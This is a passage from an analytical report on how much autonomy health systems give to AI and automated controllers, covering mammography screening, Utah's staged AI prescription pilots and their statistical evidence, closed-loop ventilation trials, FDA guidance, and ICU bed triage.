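The machine that takes the image may be part of the problem, since a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found large differences between machines. Ordinary computer faults matter too. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in Aberdeen an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and that the software could not read another 10.4% of the examinations it was meant to assess because they fell outside its criteria. Someone has to read these examinations, so a programme that had let most of its radiologists go could struggle within days.

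The saving in staff time may also be smaller than AITIC's 63.6% cut in reading. Hovda and colleagues found that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spent only 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so a cut of that size would free about 6% of their time. Replacing one of the two readers would save 3.3 full-time posts across the country, but if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, the additional assessments would need 4.6 posts. Recalls rose much less in Córdoba.

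### Acceptance in Denmark

In parts of Denmark, AI already takes the place of one of the two readers for low-risk mammograms. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, use the Danish programme to argue that clinical practice accepts a degree of AI autonomy that the ethics literature rejects. They summarise that literature as three demands, which writers usually treat as a package:

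- AI should respect the autonomy of patients and doctors.
- Clinicians should be able to monitor and challenge its outputs.
- It should never have final authority, or the same formal standing as a clinician.

They argue that the Danish arrangement strains all three. The human reader can't challenge the AI's assessment because they don't see it. That assessment carries the same weight as a radiologist's, and if the AI and the human reader disagree, the case goes to a consensus conference whether or not the reader wants it to.

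The shortage of radiologists explains some of the acceptance, but other Danish specialties are also short of staff and have not handed over comparable decisions. Jensen and Bjerring therefore propose that faster reading also makes the software acceptable, because it shortens the frightening wait for a possible cancer diagnosis. Screening also involves almost no conversation with a doctor, so the software displaces little of the doctor-patient relationship. They contrast screening with the prevention of sudden cardiac death, where patients want a physician to take responsibility for decisions such as whether to implant a device.

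Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion might suggest. They analysed policy documents and press reports, and did not interview or survey radiologists or the women being screened. If a health service uses and promotes a system, that shows its managers accept it, but not that it is ethically acceptable. The argument from anxiety also depends on the recall rate. In Córdoba, the AI strategy would have given 192 more women a false alarm. The argument has more support in Denmark, where false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after screening began using AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

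In the arrangement that Jensen and Bjerring describe, a radiologist still reads every mammogram. The AI can force a discussion, but it can't clear a woman alone. It has real authority over the procedure without making the kind of autonomous decision that AITIC tested, so Danish acceptance of this arrangement doesn't show that people would accept autonomous decisions. Andreas Lauritzen, who studied the programme in Denmark's Capital Region, says in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* that AI "is not taking over the radiologists' work".

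### No known routine use without a reader

As of December 2026, no screening programme appears to let AI clear mammograms alone in routine care. DenseBreast-info, an information site on breast imaging, states that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers the use tested in AITIC. Hovda and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as requiring human oversight of such decisions, though they think a clearer definition of oversight might one day allow AI-only reading of low-risk mammograms.

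Professional guidance is more cautious still. The November 2024 version of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests AI support for two human readers and advises against relying on one reader with AI, but rates the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. New Italian guidelines go further and let AI choose which mammograms need two human readers and which need one, much as in MASAI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*.

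England began a larger test in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. The software will replace the second human reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Because the first human reader remains, the trial will not test whether any mammogram can safely go unread by a radiologist.

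## Prescribing in Utah: supervision that loosens in stages

Utah has gone further than any known breast screening programme. Four companies there have permission to work towards letting AI prescribe drugs without a doctor approving each case. At first, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, a doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, and in the final stage, only a sample.

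Doctronic's system, which went live in January 2026, renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Nolla Health's system, which started in October 2026, assesses acne and issues the first prescription. Its price starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Utah has approved three other clinical pilots, two for renewals and one for pelvic floor exercises.

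Neither Doctronic's system nor Nolla's is known to have prescribed without a doctor's approval yet. Doctronic's latest published results, from May, come from the approval stage, and Nolla also began with one. Both therefore started at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, with plans to move to A3.

### A licensing rule set aside for one company

In Utah, normally only licensed practitioners can authorise prescriptions. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of relaxing a rule this way is to gather evidence on whether the rule itself should change.

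Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out Doctronic's terms. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action against the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed procedures. The promise lasts 12 months, so Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026. The office may extend it, and either the office or the company can end it at any time. An injured patient can still sue, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or bear the cost itself. Federal law also still applies. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review.

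Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor. The office describes that doctor as accountable for the prescription and says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the division will not enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. Once the AI issues renewals alone, this exemption could cover a doctor who has never seen the case.

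That seems fair to the doctor, who would otherwise answer for a decision they had no chance to make. But it means the name on the prescription isn't evidence that a human had authority over the decision, although it gives the pharmacist someone to call and a patient someone to sue.

### What the systems may prescribe, and to whom

A Doctronic renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
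2. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
3. A chatbot asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires.
4. If the answers fit the guidelines, the software approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the first phase, a doctor must agree before the pharmacy receives it.

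The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. It must pass the case to a doctor if the records show a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, the case is too complex or the drug may be causing a problem. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. A patient whose renewal the AI declines can get a free video consultation, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

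Some of the 192 drugs carry significant risks, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and several drugs that lower blood sugar. The office has since removed butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself trigger dangerous rhythms.

Nolla's limits are much tighter. Its system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the treatments. The limits exclude oral drugs, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

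The office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. By that standard, a first prescription for acne cream may be safer than a routine renewal of a blood thinner such as apixaban, even though only the acne prescription involves a diagnosis. A patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop using the cream, but a dose of apixaban that is no longer right could cause fatal bleeding.

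### Three stages of review

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

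Only the first row is human-in-the-loop. The other two are human-on-the-loop, and neither would count as "meaningful review" under Utah's own draft legislation.

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. The table follows Bruce, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews, which could mean 600 patients before sampling begins. The office's general rules for such pilots are stricter in places, requiring two doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the last. To leave the first stage, a system must agree with its reviewers at least 95% of the time and never miss a hard stop, which is a rule that blocks a prescription outright, such as the one on pregnancy. The rules call for this record "across hundreds of cases", which a first stage of 100 patients could hardly provide.

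The delay before a doctor reviews a prescription also matters. If a doctor spots a bad acne prescription the next day, the patient may have used the cream once or not at all. A monthly review of blood thinner prescriptions could come after the patient has finished a 30-day supply.

### What a clean record would prove

Suppose that doctors check a run of prescriptions and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

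(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of having seen no case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 |
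|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

After 100 cases without a mistake, Nolla's system could still be making a mistake for 3 in every 100 patients. After 500, the rate could still be 6 in every 1,000. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but no one could tell that from the record alone.

An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for many acne creams, but the pilot could easily miss errors that are rare and severe. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 500. If it harmed one in 10,000, the pilot would almost certainly show no such harm, and ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 cases. A system that spread across the country could treat that many people quickly, so harms too rare to appear in the pilot would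 begin to appear when doctors were checking only a sample.

The rule also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that reviewers notice every error. Some errors can't be detected by any reviewer at the time. If a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, the doctor reading her answers doesn't know either, and the case is recorded as correct.

The pilots also allow some disagreement between the system and its reviewers. A system that disagreed with them on 5 of its first 100 cases would meet the 95% requirement, yet its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. The Utah Department of Commerce sets stricter targets for a separate pilot for mental health drugs. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which still allows up to nine disagreements in the second batch. A percentage also counts a minor disagreement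 about a skin cream the same as a missed interaction with a blood thinner, so someone has to look at what each disagreement was about.

Pooling different drugs makes the record even weaker. Under Doctronic's original agreement, doctors had to approve renewals only for the first 250 patients in total. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, that is little more than one patient per drug. In practice, common drugs would have made up most of the renewals, and some drugs might not have appeared at all. The office now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, and it must still approve the move to the next phase. A clean record would then give an upper bound of 1.2% for each group, but it could still provide little evidence about an uncommon drug within a group.

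### Choosing which cases to check

Once reviewers check only a sample of prescriptions, it matters which ones they check. Suppose that 50 out of 10,000 prescriptions went to patients with unusual combinations of conditions and medicines, and that the AI got 10 of those 50 wrong and everything else right. A random 10% sample would contain one of the errors on average, and would have about a 35% chance of containing none.

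If the doctors instead checked all 50 unusual cases and 950 random ones, they could find all 10 errors with the same amount of work. For Nolla, the unusual cases might include patients just below the severity limit, blurred photographs and people who changed an answer after the system first turned them down. The random checks are still needed because nobody can list every kind of unusual case in advance.

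The sample should also include patients the AI refused or referred, since a system can look safe by turning away people it could have helped. Doctronic's agreement provides for a quarterly analysis of referred cases, and the office requires doctors in the acne pilot to review every reported adverse event and disagreement. Both are sensible, but a harm that nobody connects to the prescription won't be reported, so doctors won't review it.

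### Results from the first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. So the AI would have renewed six or seven of every 100 requests without a doctor's agreement. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

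That 91% is well below the more than 99% that the state quoted to Axios at the launch. The earlier figure probably comes from a study in Doctronic's proposal, which compared the AI's treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. Doctronic's chief executive was one of the study's researchers. Because the study covered urgent care, it was never good evidence of how often doctors would agree with the AI on renewals. The 91% would also fall short of the 95% threshold that the state sets for the acne pilot.

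The State of Utah views the results more favourably. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, that the disagreements generally carried mild risk, and that the system tends to be overcautious. If two doctors would also disagree on 9% of renewals, some of the AI's supposed errors are cases on which doctors differ. Agreement would then be a poor measure of safety, and a 95% requirement might demand more consistency from the AI than doctors achieve.

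The claim of overcaution may well describe the 28% of cases that the AI passed on, but it is harder to reconcile with the 9%. In those cases the AI recommended renewal and the doctor didn't agree, which looks like too little caution, though some of these doctors may only have wanted more information.

If those rates persisted into the sampling phase, the AI would renew 7,200 of every 10,000 requests, including about 650 that a doctor would have questioned. A 5–10% sample would catch between 32 and 65 of them. That is enough for the state to estimate the error rate accurately and decide whether to stop the programme, but the other 600 or so patients would have received their drugs without anyone questioning the renewal.

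There is little evidence of benefit so far. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but its evidence of benefits, such as round-the-clock access and help in several languages, was only anecdotal. According to the proposal, easier renewals will keep people on their medicines, but the benchmarks for the three phases cover agreement, speed, referrals and satisfaction. Clinical outcomes are left to an annual review, which is late for a one-year agreement.

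### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April 2026, strongly recommending immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. It argued that every renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

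The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and that the AI had to work through the checks the board had listed. It also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board has since set up a working group that discusses pilots with the office, and the state has asked for its help with about 40 new proposals.

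The first of those replies applies only to phase one, but the board was objecting to renewals without a clinician's judgement, which would begin in phase two. Doctronic gives a better answer in its proposal, where it points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If a busy doctor spends ten seconds on a renewal, the AI's questionnaire may be more thorough than the care it replaces. A direct comparison with ordinary renewals in Utah would settle the matter, but neither side has offered one.

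A more specific worry is that the AI checks prescription records but relies on the patient for much of its other information. A patient may not know that their kidneys have worsened enough to change the right dose of apixaban. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and weighs this against the fact that many prescribers already renew drugs with little information. The state's slides list better record access among the improvements to the pilot. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raises a related concern about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly.

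Other doctors are split. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians has "significant concerns" and that Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called the pilot "a dangerous first step". N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, sees no major cause for concern. Doctronic's Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that the system errs on the side of caution and will be "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the published results don't support the safety claim.

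Outside security testers also found potential weaknesses that someone might exploit to misuse the system. The office replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. This is reassuring for honest patients, but a prescribing system must also withstand people who give it false information.

### Learner plates in the United Kingdom

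In September 2026 the UK's national commission on regulating AI in healthcare proposed a similar staged authorisation, called "L-plates" after the red letter L that learner drivers in Britain must display. A system would start with restrictions, which would loosen as evidence accumulated. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, a day after the Utah Department of Commerce publicised the state's new pilots and outside evaluators. Detailed rules still have to specify how much evidence each step requires.

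Utah's experience suggests that those details matter more than the principle of starting supervised and loosening later. A pilot could follow that principle by moving on after 100 acne patients or after 30,000. The principle also doesn't settle whether a system that has qualified for looser supervision with common drugs should keep it when more drugs are added.

The commission also discussed assessing AI agents the way clinicians are assessed. Utah is considering a similar approach. One of the long-term models in the state's slides would give AI the equivalent of a medical licence, with FDA-evaluated training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.

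The comparison with a trainee doctor is somewhat persuasive. Medical schools and hospitals give junior doctors more independence gradually, as supervisors gain confidence in them, without waiting for proof that they will never make a rare mistake. Testers can even give an AI a harder exam, using thousands of simulated patients with rare conditions that a trainee might not see in years.

But a junior doctor's mistakes mostly affect only that doctor's patients, whereas a flaw in one program can affect everyone who uses it. A doctor is also much the same a month after passing an exam, while Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to its guidelines and safety settings, and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. After a substantial update, the first 250 clean cases come from an earlier version of the system, so the count towards 3/*n* arguably has to start again.

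## Closed-loop ventilation: automatic control at the intensive care bedside

Intensive care units already let machines change a patient's treatment without anyone approving each change. A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone, and staff traditionally adjust its settings by hand. A closed-loop ventilator measures how the patient responds and adjusts the settings itself. The Swiss company Hamilton Medical sells ventilators with a closed-loop mode called INTELLiVENT-ASV, which can run from the start of ventilation until staff remove the breathing tube.

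The mode can adjust its settings from one breath to the next. At 22 breaths a minute, a typical rate at the start of its largest trial, a patient takes more than 30,000 breaths a day. Nobody could approve every adjustment, so staff are on the loop, supervising the ventilator instead. This is at least A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, and arguably A4, because the ventilator keeps revising its own settings as the patient responds, though over days instead of months.

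### From the clinician's targets to the next breath

The trial protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), explains how staff start the closed-loop mode. *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the trial, describes how the ventilator then behaves.

1. A clinician enters the patient's sex and measured height, which give a predicted body weight, and connects two sensors. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood through the skin, and a second sensor measures carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out.
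2. The clinician chooses a preset if the patient has a particular condition, then sets target zones and alarm limits. The usual target for oxygen saturation is 92–96%, but it is 95–99% for a brain injury. Staff correct the targets once they have a laboratory measurement from the patient's blood.
3. The controller uses the carbon dioxide reading to set how much air the patient receives per minute. Formulas then give the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least work.
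4. The controller uses the oxygen reading to set the concentration of oxygen and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. For some conditions, including brain injury, staff set that pressure themselves.
5. As the patient recovers, the ventilator gradually reduces its support. It can also run a 30-minute test of breathing with minimal help, and it restores the earlier settings if the patient struggles.
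6. An alarm calls staff when a reading crosses a limit. Losing a sensor signal must also return control to them, because the controller can't steer by a reading it doesn't have. Staff can change the settings at any time.

Clinicians still decide when to remove the breathing tube. That step is much harder to reverse than a change in oxygen, since a patient who can't cope without the tube needs it put back quickly.

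### Mostly formulas and rules, with little machine learning

INTELLiVENT-ASV, like most closed-loop controllers in hospitals, relies on physiological formulas and preset rules. It did not learn its behaviour from data, so many people wouldn't call it AI. It is still a useful comparison for how clinicians and machines divide the work, because a ventilator that acts within a clinician's limits raises the same question about approval whether a formula or a neural network chooses its next setting. Its safety evidence is harder to apply to learned controllers. Engineers can work out how a formula will respond to a given reading, but a learned controller may respond oddly to patients unlike those in its training data.

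Researchers have rarely used learned ventilation controllers to treat patients. Most of these controllers are built with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions tend to lead to a rewarded outcome, such as a stable patient. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists earlier ventilation systems that their developers tested only on old patient records. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a digital twin, a computer simulation of the patient.

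The European project IntelliLung is closer to clinical use. Its learned system, described in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), recommends ventilator settings to clinicians. Under the study protocol, *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, researchers will measure how often those recommendations match the settings that staff choose. Agreement is a cautious first test, but a system that chose better settings than clinicians would score badly on it.

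Learned controllers have gone further in diabetes. In a pilot trial cited by *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a neural network kept patients' blood sugar in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for an established model-based controller. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes another pilot, in which six adults used a small network for a week. Its doses were nearly identical to those of the algorithm it replaced, so the pilot mainly tested a compact imitation of that algorithm. Anaesthesia is further behind, as four of the five learned systems summarised in *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* ran only in simulation.

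### ACTiVE found no gain in ventilator-free days

The main randomised evidence on INTELLiVENT-ASV comes from the ACTiVE trial, published in JAMA as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation if staff expected them to need it for at least a day. The researchers randomised 1,514 patients. Staff could seek written consent afterwards, and the researchers excluded 313 patients who lacked it, a similar share of each group, leaving 1,201 for analysis.

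The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with patients who died counting as zero.

| | Closed-loop (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days, median | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
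| Needed rescue treatment, mainly turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Patients in the closed-loop group spent more time within the researchers' preferred ranges for pressure, breath size and blood gases, but only 13% of patients had enough data for that comparison.

The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial "establishes safety" is a little strong. The confidence interval for deaths runs from a 14% lower to a 25% higher risk over time, so if 36.5% of patients die under conventional care, between about 32% and 43% could plausibly die with the automated mode. ACTiVE makes a large harm unlikely, but it was designed to show that automation was better, and not finding a benefit doesn't prove the two are equally safe.

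Earlier trials looked more favourable. NEJM Clinician summarises a meta-analysis of 62 trials in which automated weaning shortened ventilation by an average of 1.7 days. Its comment on ACTiVE notes that most of those trials were small or took place in units where practice varied. In ACTiVE's comparison group, staff followed a lung-protective protocol and checked three times a day whether patients could do more of their own breathing. Automation may help more where care is less consistent.

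### How often staff overrode the machine

ACTiVE's published results don't include a clear count of manual overrides. The typical patient in the closed-loop group spent 96% of their ventilated hours in the automated mode, so staff seldom switched out of it for long. But that figure doesn't capture changes staff made within the mode, such as adjusting the oxygen target.

A much smaller trial did count adjustments. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* followed 24 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, for 48 hours. Staff made a median of two manual adjustments with the automated mode and 17 without it. The automated group had more adjustments in total when the ventilator's own changes were included.

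Automation should reduce staff workload because fewer adjustments are needed, and *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* cites a review of 51 trials as showing that it does. In *Beyond equipoise*, Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful, although several of them worked on ACTiVE. They point out that neither ACTiVE nor PROMIZING, another large trial of an automated mode with neutral results, measured workload, and that training and monitoring might use up the time saved. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* describes a trial that does measure workload.

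### What the FDA expects of a closed-loop device

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers ventilators, insulin systems, anaesthesia machines and other devices that adjust treatment based on sensor readings. It is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach if it meets the legal requirements. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the FDA asks manufacturers to discuss machine-learning controllers with the agency.

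The agency recommends limits on how much a device can deliver at once, how much it can deliver in total and how fast it can change the dose. A device that mixes anaesthetic gas, for example, should never give less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air. A device should also have entrance criteria, meaning the patient information it needs before automatic control can begin.

If the device detects a fault, it should enter a fallback mode. A drug pump that loses its sensor might continue at a fixed rate while it alerts staff and shows why it switched and how much drug the patient has received. The fallback must not get in the way of a person taking over, and the manufacturer has to consider how long that person will take to react, because a fixed rate that is safe for two minutes may be dangerous after 20.

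Manufacturers should test devices under the worst conditions they can reasonably foresee, including failed sensors and patients who respond unusually. They can test in simulation, connect the real device to a simulated patient, or run animal and clinical studies. Even a rule taken from a clinical trial may need new testing. If a drug was adjusted once an hour in the trial and the device applies the same rule every minute, the patient may respond differently.

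The guidance is strictest about relying on users to intervene when something goes wrong. If the instructions require the user to recognise a dangerous situation and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that users can do so. The FDA also recommends that devices log clinician interventions and changes of mode. Trials of such devices could therefore routinely report how often clinicians overrode them.

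### Why hospitals accept this delegation

An error in automated oxygen control usually shows on a monitor within minutes, while a cancer missed at screening may stay hidden until the next mammogram. Each adjustment the controller makes is small, and the controller or a nurse can reverse it. A clinician sets the targets for each patient, unlike a screening threshold, which applies to everyone. A nurse is usually close enough to respond to an alarm.

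These safeguards depend on each other. Raising the oxygen concentration by one percentage point is trivial, but a controller that did so every minute would add 30 points in half an hour. Small steps are safe only if the feedback is accurate, the total change is limited and someone notices the trend.

Feedback also protects patients only from harms that the sensors can detect. Breaths that are too large can injure the lungs over several days while the oxygen reading stays normal. In the 24-patient trial, the automated mode kept oxygen in the best range 78% of the time, against 44%, but gave slightly larger breaths, 7.9 against 7.2 millilitres per kilogram. The protocol for ACTiVE's conventional group allowed 6 to 8. For slow harms like this, much as with screening software, only long-term outcomes in trials can show whether a ventilator's settings are safe.

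### A controller that trusts a bad sensor

A 2026 trial of automatic oxygen delivery, SAVE-O2 AI, shows how a sensor can mislead a controller. According to Critical Care Reviews, the trial covered 300 adults in four US hospitals who were receiving oxygen through a mask or nasal tube without a ventilator. About a quarter were in intensive care. Automatic control kept oxygen saturation in range 85% of the time, compared with 63% when staff adjusted the oxygen, mostly by preventing too much oxygen. It did not measurably reduce respiratory failure or deaths.

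One patient's sensor had a poor signal during sleep, and the device raised the oxygen flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute. The patient had a nosebleed afterwards. The device stayed within its limits, which capped the error but did not prevent it. None of the 152 patients had a serious adverse event, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Every patient wore two oximeters, one connected to the device and one to the hospital's monitors. Automatic control added 28 percentage points of time in range when measured by the device's oximeter and 14 when measured by the hospital's. A controller acts on its own sensor's readings, including any errors, so those readings tend to overstate the benefit.

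A steady error is harder to notice than a lost signal. Suppose an oximeter drifts until it reads four points too high. The controller holds the reading at 93% while the true saturation is 89%, and an alarm set at 90% on the same sensor never sounds. A nurse reading that oximeter would be misled too, so detecting the error requires an independent measurement, such as a blood sample. ACTiVE excluded patients whose pulse oximetry was known to be unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide poisoning, so its results provide little evidence about them.

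### When good control hides a patient's decline

A patient can also deteriorate unnoticed while the sensor works correctly. If the patient's lungs are failing, the controller might raise the oxygen concentration from 40% to 70% overnight to keep saturation at 93%. The saturation alarm would not sound because saturation stays within its limits. With manual ventilation, a nurse would have had to make those increases and would probably have wondered why they were needed.

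The FDA warns about this problem and recommends that the device display how much treatment it is giving and has given, with alarms where necessary, and warn staff when it nears its limits. In this example, an alarm at 60% oxygen would have alerted staff to the decline hours before the controller reached its limit.

### Skills that staff need but seldom use

A fallback mode is useful only if someone nearby can run a ventilator by hand. Staff who make two adjustments in 48 hours get much less practice than staff who make 17, and may face their first difficult adjustment in months when the automation fails. Trials that follow patients for 90 days can't show whether staff lose skills over several years.

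*Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients* tested conventional ventilation before the automated mode, partly because earlier work had found that staff who switched back tended to copy the machine's settings. This hints at dependence, but it isn't proof of lost skill, since copying settings that have been working may be sensible. It does mean that the machine's settings can stay in use after staff take back control. The FDA suggests simulator training in which staff experience automation failures and their own overreliance. Hospitals could also have staff ventilate some patients manually to stay in practice.

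Staffing may be the bigger risk. Schultz and colleagues hope that automation could let clinicians look after more patients safely, which would especially help units that close beds for lack of nurses. But each extra patient makes it less likely that a nurse is free when an alarm sounds. In SAVE-O2 AI, staff typically assessed patients every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. The device's alarm sounded only in the patient's room, so the researchers kept the hospital's own oximeter connected to central monitoring. A hospital that used closed-loop control to justify fewer nurses would remove one of the safeguards that made the delegation acceptable, and ACTiVE's results would no longer be good evidence that its patients were safe.

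## Intensive care triage: deciding who gets a bed

Some ventilators can adjust a patient's oxygen automatically, but no hospital appears to let AI allocate intensive care beds by itself, and better software might not change that. A doctor with one free bed has to judge how much each patient would gain from it, which nobody can fully check even afterwards. The doctor must also judge whose gain matters most, which is a question of values.

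### Who admits, refuses and discharges

Typically, a ward or emergency doctor refers a patient and an intensive care specialist decides whether to admit them. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* (Robert, Coudroy and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,602 referrals to ten French units over 90 days. None of the units had a standard admission protocol, so the senior doctor in charge judged who was too sick or too well to benefit. The doctors admitted 1,139 patients immediately and refused 463. They considered 148 of these too well and 122 too sick, and had no free bed for the other 193.

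*Analysis of patients assessed but not admitted to ICU* (Martinez Lopez, Nieto Gonzalez and colleagues, 2016) found that a lack of beds accounted for only 8% of 1,297 refusals at a hospital in Málaga. But a shortage can also affect how often doctors refuse patients for other reasons. In the French units that most often ran out of beds, doctors judged 9.0% of referred patients too sick to benefit, compared with 6.3% in the other units. The patients referred to the units short of beds were four years older on average, which may explain part of the gap.

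A unit can also make room by discharging someone early, which shifts the risk from the new patient to the current one. *The current state of intensive care unit discharge practices* (Hiller, Burisch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 219 clinicians from 40 countries. The intensive care clinician on duty usually made the final decision, and 56% of those who answered the question said their unit had no specific discharge criteria. Respondents gave pressure on beds as one of the main reasons for discharging patients too soon.

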